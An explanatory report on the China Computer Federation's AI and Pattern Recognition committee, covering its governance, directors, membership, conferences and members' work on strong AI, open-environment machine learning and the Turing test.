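# The China Computer Federation's Technical Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition and Its Work on Trustworthy AI

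## The committee, its leaders and its members

The Technical Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition (人工智能与模式识别专业委员会) is a branch of the China Computer Federation (CCF), China's national learned society for computing. Most of its members are university researchers who work on machine learning (programs that improve by training on data) or pattern recognition (sorting images, sounds and other signals into categories). A director (主任) heads the committee, with deputy directors and a secretary-general. Liang Jiye of Shanxi University has been director since 2024.

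The committee is of interest for trustworthy AI mainly because of the people who have served on it. It is hard to tell which of their work to credit to the committee, because its leading members tend to hold posts in several societies at once and do their research in university laboratories that belong to none of these societies.

### What a CCF committee may do

The China Computer Federation (CCF) dates from 1962. It says it has 100,000 paid members and 40 technical committees, and that it runs "independently with no funding from government". Its charter, *中国计算机学会章程* (2024), which its members' congress passed on 29 October 2023, limits that independence. Under the charter, the CCF upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, sets up a Party organisation, and accepts supervision from the Ministry of Civil Affairs and the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for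 scientific societies. The charter also permits income from government grants, so the CCF is not bound by any rule to operate without government funding, as it says it does.

The charter gives the CCF a wide remit, covering conferences, studies of research strategy, advice to government and a part in drafting technical standards. A technical committee may do some of this work under close control. It has no legal personality and may not write its own charter or create branches. Its money goes through the CCF's account, and the CCF is legally liable for what it does. The CCF's board decides whether a branch exists and approves the appointment of its head.

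The China Computer Federation (CCF) also keeps tight control of the committee's day-to-day work. Under its rules on events, *CCF 关于主办和参与活动的规定* (2020), only the CCF itself can host (主办) an event, which it then owns and is politically, legally and financially responsible for. A committee can only organise (承办) the event, and it must send headquarters a budget two months in advance under *CCF 专委财务管理办法* (2020). A prize created by a committee counts as a CCF award only once the CCF's awards committee has approved it, according to the CCF's *奖励条例* (2024). Members work as volunteers. The CCF's rules on fees, *专委活动劳务费发放细则* (2022), describe technical committees as its core academic branches and don't allow members to be paid for speaking at their own committee's workshops.

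All this makes credit hard to assign. "Hosted by the CCF" on a conference programme could describe a meeting that this committee planned and staffed entirely, or one it had no part in. Standards and policy advice are also hard to attribute. The China Computer Federation's *Technical Committees* includes strategy research and technical standards in the mission of every technical committee. But the federation's *17 Working Committees and their functions* assigns the development of CCF standards to a separate Committee on Standards, and recommendations to the authorities to a separate Committee on Public Policies. A CCF standard on AI, if one exists, would therefore not by itself be evidence of this committee's work.

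### Two bodies that look similar

The CCF lists its Computer Vision committee separately from the AI and Pattern Recognition committee, though the two are easy to confuse because computer vision is largely pattern recognition applied to images. The vision committee has its own website, recruits its own members and publishes its own newsletter, whose second issue of 2025 was its 44th overall (China Computer Federation, 2025). But the newsletter's editor-in-chief, Wang Ruiping of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its interview column editor, Zhang Junping of Fudan University, both appear on an old roster of the AI and Pattern Recognition committee.

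The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) is a separate society from the CCF. Its chairman in July 2025 was Dai Qionghai, according to China Daily's *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025). The CCF's president at the time was Sun Ninghui, who had succeeded Mei Hong in January 2024, according to the China Computer Federation's *The Inauguration Ceremony of 13th CCF Board Chair Held in Beijing* (2024). The two societies sometimes run events together, and a laboratory notice, *Professor Yirui Wu Invited as Area Chair for PRCV 2025 (CCF-C)*, lists both among the four organisers of that year's Pattern Recognition and Computer Vision conference. The committee's three most recent directors have all held CAAI office: Zhou Zhihua as a vice president, Yu Jian as deputy secretary-general and Liang as a standing council member. When one of them speaks on AI policy, readers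 therefore need to check which society he is speaking for.

### What "trustworthy AI" means

Trustworthy AI is reliable, robust, explainable, fair and accountable, and it protects privacy. A robust model keeps working when its inputs are disturbed or differ from its training data.

The main early Chinese statement of the idea was the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021. It came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD, rather than from either learned society. The white paper describes stability, explainability and fairness as the issues that concern everyone. Its goal is AI that is controllable, reliable, transparent and explainable, with privacy protection, clear responsibilities, and diversity and tolerance. Most of that would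 fit into the principles that the G20 countries adopted in 2019, which the preface cites. The stress on control also has a domestic source. The preface quotes Xi Jinping's demand, at a Politburo study session in October 2018, that AI be secure, reliable and controllable.

In the white paper, CAICT and JD called for more use of federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners, and of differential privacy, which adds measured noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. They also asked for legislation and commercial AI insurance, and advised caution in research on artificial general intelligence. In April 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) described a pilot guideline that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments had since issued. The guideline turns such principles into an ethics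 review, with six aspects to examine and rules for its scope, procedure and supervision.

Three JD employees once sat on the committee, which gives it a small link to the white paper by CAICT and JD Explore Academy. However, they worked in JD's finance and urban-computing businesses.

### The directors

Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University was director before 2020. An undated roster on the China Computer Federation's website lists him as director, Yu Jian of Beijing Jiaotong University as secretary-general, and Feng Jufu of Peking University, Ouyang Dantong of Jilin University and Zhang Changshui of Tsinghua University as deputy directors. Yu's faculty page at Beijing Jiaotong University, *于剑*, lists him as both deputy director and secretary-general from April 2008 to December 2015, and as secretary-general alone from January 2016 to December 2019. Since the roster lists him only as secretary-general,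 it dates from 2016–2019, probably from the later part of that period, because the web addresses of the officers' portraits contain the date 17 March 2017.

The start date of Zhou's directorship is less clear. The biography that Nanjing University (2025) published when he joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences lists many of his offices but not this one. His highest honours came after he had left the post. In October 2020 the CCF and the Association for Computing Machinery, an international computing society, made him the first winner of their joint AI prize. The China Computer Federation's *First Recipient of 2020 CCF-ACM Award for AI* (2020) highlights his work on ensemble learning, which combines many models into one, and on multi-label learning, which handles data that belong to several categories at once. The Academy elected him in November 2025 as one of 73 new members. These honours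 for his research help explain why the committee wanted him as director, but they don't show what it did under him.

Yu took over in January 2020 and served until December 2023. By then he had been an officer for nearly sixteen consecutive years. He is more likely than Zhou to be the person who shaped how the committee runs, based on length of service alone.

Jiye Liang of Shanxi University succeeded Yu as director. His faculty page, *梁吉业*, lists him as the current director, and his English homepage, *Jiye Liang*, dates the post "2024-now". The homepage also calls him "the Director of CCF", but the Chinese page makes clear that he is a member of the society's board (理事), not its head. If the committee keeps to its usual calendar, his term ends in December 2027. Yu's last two posts each ran for exactly four years. Several CCF committees seem to share this cycle, since Hong Kong Polytechnic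 University's *China Computer Federation (External organisation)* records a seat on the theoretical computer science committee with the same dates as Yu's directorship.

Liang was already a standing member, one rank below the officers, on the roster from Zhou's time, and Yu had been on the academic board of Liang's laboratory at Shanxi since December 2016. Of the three directors, Liang also has the most obvious formal tie to AI ethics, through a personal appointment to the Education Ministry's science and technology commission. His faculty page lists him in the commission's special committee work on AI, blockchain and research ethics.

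### Who had the seats

The roster has 177 names: five officers, eleven honorary members, fifteen standing members and 146 ordinary members. It describes the committee under Zhou, not the present membership, and some of it was out of date even then. It lists Pan Yunhe as president of Zhejiang University, a job he had left in 2006, and Zheng Yu as a vice president of JD's finance group, but with a Microsoft e-mail address.

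| Institution | Seats | Officers and standing members among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing University | 14 | Zhou Zhihua (director), Gao Yang |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes, together | 10 | He Qing, Tao Jianhua |
| Peking University | 6 | Feng Jufu (deputy director) |
| Tsinghua University | 6 | Zhang Changshui (deputy director) |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 6 | Yu Jian (secretary-general) |
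| Shanxi University | 5 | Liang Jiye, Wang Wenjian |
| Southeast University | 5 | Zhang Minling |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 5 | Du Junping |
| South China University of Technology | 5 | none |
| Companies, together | 8 | Zheng Yu (JD) |

Nanjing University's fourteen seats were about 8% of the total. Together, the universities in the city of Nanjing, including Southeast, held 29 seats, or one in six. Few members came from industry. JD had three, and the ride-hailing company Didi, IBM's Chinese research laboratory, the online bank WeBank, the server maker Inspur and the start-up Tianrang had one each. Nobody was listed under Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei, so the committee may be of limited use as a route into the companies that build China's large models. Five members came from military institutes and academies.

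The honorary members were the most prominent nationally. Gao Wen of Peking University was president of the CCF at around this time, according to MDWiki's *China Computer Federation*. Huai Jinpeng of Beihang University became China's education minister in 2021. Five of the eleven, including Pan and the General Staff researcher Li Deyi, are listed as academicians. An honorary seat is probably more a mark of seniority than a job, and there is no sign that Gao or Huai used theirs to convey the committee's views to the government.

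The roster clearly shows that seats went to people who already worked together. Four of the Nanjing members gave e-mail addresses at LAMDA, Zhou's machine-learning group. Liang's publication list includes all four of the other Shanxi members as co-authors, and Yu has also published with four of the five other members from Beijing Jiaotong. Li Deyi edited an AI textbook in 2018 with Yu as executive editor.

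Zhu Jun of Tsinghua and Wang Liwei of Peking University, who have both worked on making models robust, were ordinary members of the committee. Its officers could have asked them to speak or write on the subject, but their membership is not evidence that the committee chose their research topics, paid for the work or endorsed the results. The first two are unlikely because, under the CCF's rules, a committee has no independent budget and its members are volunteers.

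A weaker inference may hold, that officers bring in colleagues they know. Nanjing has a very strong machine-learning department and might have had fourteen seats under any director. Beijing Jiaotong's seats are harder to explain that way, because it had as many as Tsinghua or Peking University and was the home university of the man who had been secretary-general since 2008. A roster from Liang's term would be a fair test, since Shanxi's share should have grown and Nanjing's should have shrunk if the inference is right.

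## Meetings and reports

The committee's best-documented activity is the CCF AI Conference (CCFAI), which it helps organise every two years. It also runs a lecture series at universities and has supported a conference on data mining. The programmes of these events in 2020 and 2021 list no session or talk specifically on trustworthy AI.

### Two conferences with similar names

Two AI conferences carry the CCF's name and are easy to confuse. CCFAI met in Kunming in August 2017, and the CCF International Conference on Artificial Intelligence (CCF-ICAI) first met a year later. They seem to be separate series. Zhang Minling, a standing member of the committee, co-chaired the programmes of both, and his list of roles at Southeast University has separate entries for CCFAI in 2017 and CCF-ICAI in 2019.

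The committee's part in CCFAI is clear. In 2021 it organised the conference in Yantai, a port in Shandong province, together with Yantai University and Shandong University of Architecture, according to CCF (2021). The CCF was the host, as its rules require. More than 1,000 people attended between 22 and 24 July, when Yu Jian was director. There were six breakout sessions:

- agents and multi-agent systems
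- knowledge representation and reasoning
- "intelligent ocean"
- cluster analysis
- social network analysis and mining
- causal learning

The programme also had an industry summit and two forums, one on women scientists and one on young scholars. It's unclear which of the three organisers chose the topics, though the location probably inspired the session on the ocean.

The next conference was due in Urumqi, presumably in 2023. Searches for the 2023 and 2025 conferences returned no results, so the Yantai conference is the latest confirmed.

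The committee's part in CCF-ICAI is harder to establish. The first meeting was held in Jinan on 9–10 August 2018, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2018) contains 17 of the 82 papers submitted. The second was held in Xuzhou on 22–23 August 2019, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Knight, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contains 23 of 97. The publisher's descriptions of the two volumes do not name the committee as an organiser, but its members included three of the four editors in 2018 (Zheng Yu, Gao Yang and Zhou Zhihua, then its director) and two of the four in 2019 (Zhang Changshui, a deputy director, and Zhang Minling).

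With so many of its senior members taking part, the committee was very probably involved in CCF-ICAI. But the CCF could also have recruited them directly, since they were among the best-known machine-learning researchers in China. It's also unclear whether there was a third meeting. If CCFAI was already meeting every two years, it was due in the year of the Xuzhou meeting, so the two conferences may have been held together.

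### Conferences that other bodies run

The committee had a smaller formal role in the China Conference on Data Mining, held in Changsha on 17–19 August 2020. CCF's *Latest Development in Data Mining* (2020) names the CCF and CAAI as joint hosts. Hunan University and two local computing bodies organised the event. The committee was one of three supporters, alongside CAAI's machine-learning committee and the Hunan Association for Science and Technology. More than 400 people attended, and over 50,000 watched online.

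"Supported" (支持) usually implies little commitment. Under the China Computer Federation's rules on academic events, when the CCF supports another body's event, it doesn't own any of it and takes no legal, political or financial responsibility. The rules cover the CCF itself rather than its committees, but the committee's support was probably no more binding.

In practice the committee may have done more than that. Four of the six session topics at Yantai had already appeared at Changsha the year before: agents, knowledge representation, clustering and social networks. Both conferences had a forum on women scientists. Zhang Minling, who co-chaired the Changsha programme, had a seat on both supporting committees. A speaker biography in a June 2020 China Computer Federation notice describes him as a standing member of this committee and secretary-general of CAAI's. The same small group of people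 may therefore have planned much of both conferences, whatever their committees' formal roles.

The China Symposium on Machine Learning and Applications (MLA) has close personal ties to the committee, but there is no evidence of a formal link. Two units of Tianjin University hosted the 17th symposium on 1–3 November 2019, with support from Intel's Chinese arm and four other companies. More than 2,000 teachers and students came. Zhou, in his last months as director, spoke about the history of the series, according to Tianjin University's *Professor Zhou Zhihua introduces series seminars at MLA 2019*, which gives his title as dean of Nanjing University's AI school. Zhang Minling co-chaired the programme each year from 2018 to 2020. Both men could easily have taken part as university researchers, so MLA shouldn't count as the committee's work unless a programme names the committee.

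The CCF's Computer Vision committee runs the Chinese Conference on Pattern Recognition and Computer Vision (PRCV) jointly with committees of CAAI, the Chinese Association of Automation and the China Society of Image and Graphics, according to CCF-CV's *CCFCV 专委会简报* (2025). The Technical Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition is not one of the organisers, despite its name.

### Campus lectures

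The committee's lecture series, 走进高校 ("into the universities"), had reached its 25th event by 13 June 2020. The Computer Vision committee's series of the same Chinese name reached its 144th event in May 2025, so the name alone doesn't show which committee held an event.

The computer school of the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan organised the 25th lecture, which was online and free. Jiang Liangxiao, a professor there and a member of the committee, chaired it. The subject was weakly supervised learning, which means training a model when good labels are scarce. A label is the answer a model should learn to give for a training example, such as "cat" for a photo of a cat. The China Computer Federation notice describes three versions of the problem, in which labels are too coarse, missing for most examples, or sometimes wrong.

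There were three talks of 40 minutes each, with five minutes for questions. All three speakers came from universities in Nanjing, as did many members on the committee's old roster.

Zhang Minling spoke on partial labels, where each training example comes with several candidate labels and not all of them are valid. For example, a news photo might show three people and have a caption that lists three names without matching them to faces. In the usual form of the problem, the learner gets a face and a set of possible names, one of which is right. One approach treats every name in the set as equally likely and averages over them, so the wrong names can make the model less accurate. Another trains the model on its own guess at the right name and then revises the guess, but an early mistake can reinforce itself. According to Zhang's abstract, the talk would give an overview of the field and present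 some of his group's recent results.

Zhang Jing of Nanjing University of Science and Technology spoke on crowdsourcing, where a company pays many non-experts online to label its data. This is cheap, but the labels contain mistakes. The simplest fix is to have several people label each item and take the majority vote. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

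The talk covered classic algorithms for inferring the true label, the better of which give more weight to votes from more accurate people. A common method gives a person with accuracy *p* a weight of ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and can outvote five people who are each right 60% of the time, whose combined weight is 2.03. Since nobody knows these accuracies in advance, the algorithm starts with a majority vote, scores each person against the result, recalculates the labels with the new weights, and repeats until the labels stop changing. Zhang Jing also discussed using a trained model to find and correct bad labels.

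In the third talk, Huang Shengjun of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics discussed active learning, in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples that would be most useful to label. His group had used it to predict and optimise the performance of variable-cycle aircraft engines.

### The national congress and the CCF's reports

The CCF's largest meeting is its annual China National Computer Congress. The 2025 congress, held in Harbin on 22–25 October, had more than 12,000 registrations, according to Harbin Institute of Technology's *Top scholars gathered to attend the international event* (2025). The CCF hosted it, with two Harbin universities as co-organisers. A general search found no forum there under the committee's name. It is unclear whether the committee ran one in 2026 or has written chapters for the CCF's reports on the progress of computing.

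### How much of this concerned trustworthy AI

The table below gives a rough idea of the committee's priorities. It counts items that have robustness, explanation, fairness, privacy or safety as a main subject, according to the title or, where there is one, the abstract.

| Event | Committee's part | Items counted | On trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF-ICAI 2018, Jinan | unclear | 5 proceedings headings, covering 17 papers | 0 |
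| CCF-ICAI 2019, Xuzhou | unclear | 5 proceedings headings, covering 23 papers | 0 |
| 25th campus lecture, June 2020 | its own series | 3 talks | 0 |
| Data mining conference 2020, Changsha | supporter | 7 sessions and 2 forums | 0 |
| CCFAI 2021, Yantai | co-organiser | 6 sessions, 2 forums and a summit | 0 |

None of the 31 items qualifies. Zhang Jing's talk is probably the closest, because a model trained on bad labels is likely to be unreliable, and a looser rule would include it. But its abstract is mainly about the cost and quality of labelling, and robustness usually means coping with disturbed or unfamiliar inputs. Huang's talk dealt with aircraft engines, where safety matters a great deal, but his abstract is also about the cost of labelling. One of the Yantai sessions was on causal learning, which can help to explain a model's predictions or keep them accurate when conditions change.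 Causal learning also has many other uses, so the session's title isn't enough to include it.

The result for the two CCF-ICAI meetings is weak evidence. A paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) would fit well under "deep learning", a heading in the 2019 proceedings, and several of the 40 papers could be on that subject. The call for papers is slightly more informative. The topics in MyHuiban's *ICAI 2019* include planning, reasoning, language and robotics, but not safety or robustness. However, the list was explicitly not exhaustive, so researchers could still have submitted papers on either.

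The campus lecture is also weak evidence. Even if a fifth of the talks in the series were about trustworthy AI, there would be about a 50% chance that none of three talks picked at random covered it. These three also shared a theme, so they are closer to a single observation than to three independent ones.

The 2021 conference in Yantai is the most informative case, because the committee was an organiser and the choice of sessions reflects the organisers' priorities. They scheduled a session on the ocean but none on robustness or explanation, although robustness was already a large research field and the Chinese white paper on trustworthy AI came out the same month. Trustworthy AI doesn't seem to have been a priority for the conference, though individual speakers may well have discussed it. The committee's priorities may have changed since, as this was before ChatGPT and before Liang Jiye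 became director.

Members have taken part in more relevant meetings elsewhere. In May 2024 Zhang Minling co-chaired the first International Workshop on Robust Machine Learning in Open Environment, in Taipei. In an open environment, the classes, features, data or goals can change after training, so the workshop was directly about trustworthy AI. But it was part of the Pacific-Asia Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining, and his list of roles at Southeast University doesn't connect it with the committee.

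Yu Jian, by then a former director of the Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition committee, spoke at a Computer Vision committee seminar in Dalian in April 2025, CCF-CV reported. Another speaker, Zhang Xinpeng of Shanghai University, explained how digital watermarks can help trace AI-generated content.

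## What two directors have argued about strong AI and reliable machine learning

Zhou Zhihua's essay on strong AI and Yu Jian's paper on the Turing test date from their terms as director. Zhou's article on machine learning in changing conditions came out in 2022, after he had left the post. These are personal positions, not committee policy. In the 2022 article, Zhou gives only his university address and describes the article as mostly a summary of work by himself and his colleagues.

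### Zhou's essay on strong AI

Zhou's two-page essay 关于强人工智能 ("On strong AI") appeared in the January 2018 issue of the CCF's magazine. Huang Tiejun of Peking University published another two-page essay on the subject in the next issue, apparently as a reply. A search found neither the text of Zhou's essay nor a scholarly translation, so it isn't possible to confirm how he defined strong AI or whether he thought researchers should pursue it.

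His definition would matter a lot, because people use the term "strong AI" in two ways. *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021) traces the term to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a computer program's instructions for responding to Chinese characters slipped under the door. His replies could convince a Chinese speaker outside, but he understands none of them. Searle thinks strong AI would need real understanding, and that no program can have it just by following rules.

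Other writers use "strong AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually about what a machine can do. For example, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) translates the title of Zhou's essay as "Views on artificial general intelligence". Tests can measure progress towards AGI, but Searle would deny that an AI understood anything even if it matched people at every task. The case against building strong AI also depends on which meaning is intended. Someone who objects to creating conscious machines may not object to very capable ones, while someone who fears losing control of AI has reason to worry about both.

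Huang co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues, as did Gao Wen, an honorary member on the committee's old roster. They identify three sources of danger in strong AI: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. Only the third needs something like consciousness, so the first two could already apply to a capable system without it. Their remedies include making models explainable, strictly limiting the values built into an AGI, and choosing its motives. They also want China to train more researchers in strong AI, so they evidently expect the work to go ahead. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang among the Chinese scientists most vocal about safety.

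*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, provides some evidence of what other Chinese researchers think. It reports a survey with 1,032 valid responses, for which the organisers invited some experts through the CCF. Most respondents favoured developing strong AI. AI professionals and natural scientists were more confident about this than scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Most did not expect strong AI within ten years, and more of them thought it likely after 2050. All the answers predate GPT-4, and AI has advanced so quickly since that the same people might now give much earlier dates.

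The centre's director, Yi Zeng, is more worried than those results might suggest. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American AI-safety institute, quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause "the extinction of humankind". He has also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. His view is compatible with the survey majority's, since someone could want strong AI eventually and still think that developers are moving too fast.

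Some leading Chinese researchers now openly aim to build general AI. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) summarises an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who wants China to explore several routes to it at once, including modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. Zhu shares the United States' goal of general AI but thinks the country relies too much on large language models, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. The claim that mainstream research is not aiming at strong AI is harder to defend today than it was in 2018.

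### Machine learning in an open environment

Zhou's later article, *Open-environment Machine Learning* (2022), is about the more immediate problem of keeping a model reliable after its environment changes. Most machine-learning research assumes a fixed environment, but Zhou considers what happens when the classes, the features describing each input, the data or the goal change.

His main example is a model that monitors forest diseases using signals from sensors. An invasive insect may bring a disease new to the region. Some sensors run out of battery, and staff install others. A model built in summer also has to work in winter. Once the system is accurate enough, its operators may care more about saving energy than improving accuracy further.

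Zhou argues that simulating the changes in advance and training the model on the results works only if the user knows roughly what will change and how. If the user instead waits for real examples, a neural network trained only on the new data may lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining it on all the data it has ever received could take too much storage and computing power. Zhou would therefore like a model that adapts through small updates, ideally without keeping all the old data.

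Large pretrained models weaken his argument somewhat. They are trained on so much text and so many images that fewer things are new to them, and they can often recognise a class from a description alone, which is called zero-shot learning. Zhou distinguishes zero-shot learning from his own problem because it assumes someone already knows the class exists and can describe it. A large model's training data may cover a pest from another continent, but it probably doesn't include that pest's effect on one forest's sensor readings.

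### New classes, with a worked example

Suppose the forest monitor receives 10,000 inputs, and 5% of them come from trees with a disease that was absent from its training data. A classifier that must choose a known class gets all 500 of these wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 95%, and its output doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Adding a detector that catches 80% of the new class and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,500 inputs would send 400 genuine cases and 285 false alarms to a person. If that person always finds the right answer, errors would fall from 500 to 100. The 685 checks would then prevent 400 errors, so the detector is worth using if preventing one error is worth more than 685/400, or about 1.7, checks.

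The table shows how this changes if the new disease is rarer or the detector gives more false alarms. The detector still catches 80% of the new class in every row.

| Share of inputs in the new class | False-alarm rate | Genuine cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are genuine | Checks per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 400 | 285 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 3.4 |
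| 0.5% | 3% | 40 | 299 | 12% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 40 | 995 | 4% | 26 |

Finding an invasive pest early may be worth even 26 checks. But people who find one real case in every 26 flags may stop looking carefully, and the detector would then prevent fewer errors than one would expect from the table.

Zhou suggests finding new classes through anomaly detection. Isolation forest, a method he developed with two colleagues in 2008, repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual input tends to be separated from the rest after fewer splits than a typical one. This works for finding a new class if its members are more unusual than even the most unusual members of the known classes. Otherwise, a new disease may look just like an unusual case of a known one. Choosing different features can sometimes separate the two, but Zhou accepts that detection isn't always possible.

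Older methods can refuse to classify an unfamiliar input, but he also wants the model to learn the new class once a person has labelled a few examples. In the forest example, suppose the updated model classifies 90% of the new disease correctly. It would then make 50 errors on that disease in the next 10,000 inputs, without a person having to check the inputs. However, if the update also made it misclassify 4.7% of the inputs from known classes, the total number of errors would return to about 500.

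To limit this damage, Zhou recommends models made of decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, and each branch ends in a leaf, which holds an answer. Adding a new class changes only the leaves that the class reaches, so most of the model stays the same, and the update needs no stored data from the known classes.

The problem is harder when the new class was already in the training data but people had mistaken it for a known one. This could easily happen in a forest, where the first trees with a new disease may look like trees damaged by drought. Zhou knew of only one very preliminary study of this problem.

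*OEBench* (2023), a study of streams of real-world data, also reports that new classes can substantially reduce accuracy. It treats unusual inputs and new classes as one challenge, which a system can handle by either removing the inputs or learning the new class. A system that removes unusual inputs might delete the first evidence of a new disease.

### Changing features

A model has a different problem when a sensor fails, because it no longer receives one of the inputs it learned to use. If all the old features vanish and unrelated ones replace them, Zhou says, the old model is usually of no help. But often some survive. His solution is to train two models before the change, one on all the features (*x*) and the other on only those that will survive (*x*ˢ). With weights *w* and *w*ˢ, training minimises

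Σ(⟨*w*, *x*⟩ − *y*)² + Σ(⟨*w*ˢ, *x*ˢ⟩ − *y*)² + αΣ(⟨*w*, *x*⟩ − ⟨*w*ˢ, *x*ˢ⟩)² + γ(‖*w*‖² + ‖*w*ˢ‖²)

Here ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ is the first model's prediction, a weighted sum of the features, and *y* is the correct answer. The first two terms penalise each model's errors. The third penalises disagreement between the models, so the smaller one learns to match the one with more information. The last term keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). The user sets α and γ, which control how much the last two terms count.

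The smaller model still works after the change, and the system can combine that model's predictions with those of a third model trained on the surviving and new features together. However, someone must know beforehand which features will survive. This may be possible when batteries have known lifetimes, but not when a storm destroys sensors.

The old model can be useful even after all the old features are gone, if the new sensors start before the old ones stop. During the overlap, the system learns to estimate the old readings from the new ones. Once the old sensors stop, it feeds these estimates to the old model and takes a weighted combination of that model's predictions and a new model's. Zhou reports a proof that the combination's total loss is comparable to the better model's. This protects the user from relying on the wrong model, but it doesn't help much if both are bad.

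New features are also easy to waste. The simplest approach is to ignore them, which *OEBench* notes can mean throwing away valuable information.

### Shifting data and changing goals

The distribution of the data can also change while the classes and features stay the same, for example when winter arrives. Zhou accepts that no method can cope if it changes arbitrarily at every moment, so he assumes that the latest inputs resemble recent ones. A system can then keep only a window of recent data, give older data less weight, or maintain several models and adjust how much each one counts.

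If each input's weight falls by 1% whenever another arrives, an input keeps about 37% of its original weight after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. A model with a short memory adapts quickly but has less data to learn from. With a short memory, the forest monitor would also lose what it had learned about each winter before the next one, whereas a system with several models could keep a winter model and reuse it.

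Zhou says that researchers have rarely studied changes in the goal. If the possible goals are known, a developer can look for a set of models where no model is worse than another on every goal. For the forest, one model might be very accurate but use a lot of energy, and another might be slightly less accurate but use much less energy. The operators could then switch between them without collecting new data. Users who can't state their goal may still be able to say which of two models they prefer, and Zhou cites his work with a colleague on learning from such comparisons. Chatbot developers now use human preferences in a similar way, on a much larger scale.

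### Performance in rare cases

The article's closest link to trustworthy AI is what Zhou says about rare events. He wants a model to be excellent on common inputs and at least tolerable on rare ones. Let *E*₁ be its error rate on common inputs and *E*₂ its error rate on rare inputs. He asks for

P(*E*₁ ≤ ε₁) ≥ 1 − δ₁ and P(*E*₂ ≤ ε₂) ≥ 1 − δ₂, where ε₁ ≤ ε₂ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the highest error rate the user can tolerate, and each δ is the accepted chance of missing a target. When the model meets both targets, the weighted total *E*₁ + γ*E*₂ is at most (1 + γ)ε, where γ sets how much the rare cases count.

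The article doesn't provide a general method for meeting this specification. Zhou wants the limit to hold whatever changes occur, but the formula allows some chance of failure. If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 5%, the chance of missing at least one target could be as high as 10%. *E*₂ is also hard to estimate when the rare inputs include kinds nobody has seen.

Ordinary testing can make such a model look much safer than it is. Suppose that a typical input causes a loss of 1, but one input in 10,000 causes a loss of a million. The true average loss is about 101. A test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of including no rare cases, and it would then give an average of 1. Zhou gives a related warning about heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common enough to make sample averages misleading. He adds that smoothing the data to remove noise may also remove the signs of a rare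 but important event.

The article is more useful as a list of problems than as evidence that anyone has solved them. Zhou says that methods for handling new classes in a stream of data rely mostly on rules of thumb, with little theory behind them. He discusses each kind of change separately, although they often happen together. For example, a new pest could arrive in winter as several sensors fail, and the detector might mistake the missing signals for a disease.

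Zhou's "learnware" proposal is that people share trained models, each with a specification of what it can do. In principle, a clear specification could make a model easier to understand and spare its owner from sharing the training data. But a more detailed specification might reveal more about those data. Zhou doesn't examine either issue in the 2022 article. He mentions learnware only in the last sentence, where he says that one of its desired properties is good performance in ordinary cases combined with tolerable performance in bad ones. A search for later results found none.

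### Yu on the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In *Brilliance and Darkness*, Yu (2020) reviews the test and its variants and asks whether they are possible in theory and practical to build. He mainly objects that the test depends on assumptions behind the classical definition of a concept. He says these assumptions don't fit everyday life or social science, which he considers a serious theoretical problem for AI.

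On the classical view, a concept is defined by fixed conditions that everything it covers meets and nothing else does. People's actual concepts are often looser. Two people can disagree about whether chess is a sport without either misunderstanding the word. If "intelligent" is also a loose concept, two judges could reach different verdicts on the same conversation, and neither would have to be wrong.

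In *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence*, Deng Ketao and Zhang Guihong argue that Turing never claimed that passing the test would make a machine intelligent, and that it is a mistake to read the test as a definition. This suggests a possible reply to Yu. If Deng and Zhang are right, a flaw in the definition of intelligence weakens Turing's position less. Yu's objection would still apply to anyone who treats a pass as proof of intelligence.

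Yu questions the assumptions behind the Turing test, and fluent chatbots don't resolve that criticism, although they have made the test seem easier to pass. His 2023 paper with Sang Jitao, on ChatGPT's implications for the future of AI, cites his Turing test paper.

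## Members' research on robust and safe models

The China Computer Federation's pre-2020 roster lists Wang Liwei of Peking University, Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University and Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University as ordinary members of the committee. It is unclear whether any of them is still a member. Wang's group has built image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness to small changes in the image. Zhu and Sang have co-written papers on the safety of large language models, for which nobody has a comparable guarantee.

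Wang's and Zhu's e-mail addresses on the roster match those on their papers, so the people listed on the roster are the ones who wrote the papers. Sang's match is by name only.

### Adversarial examples

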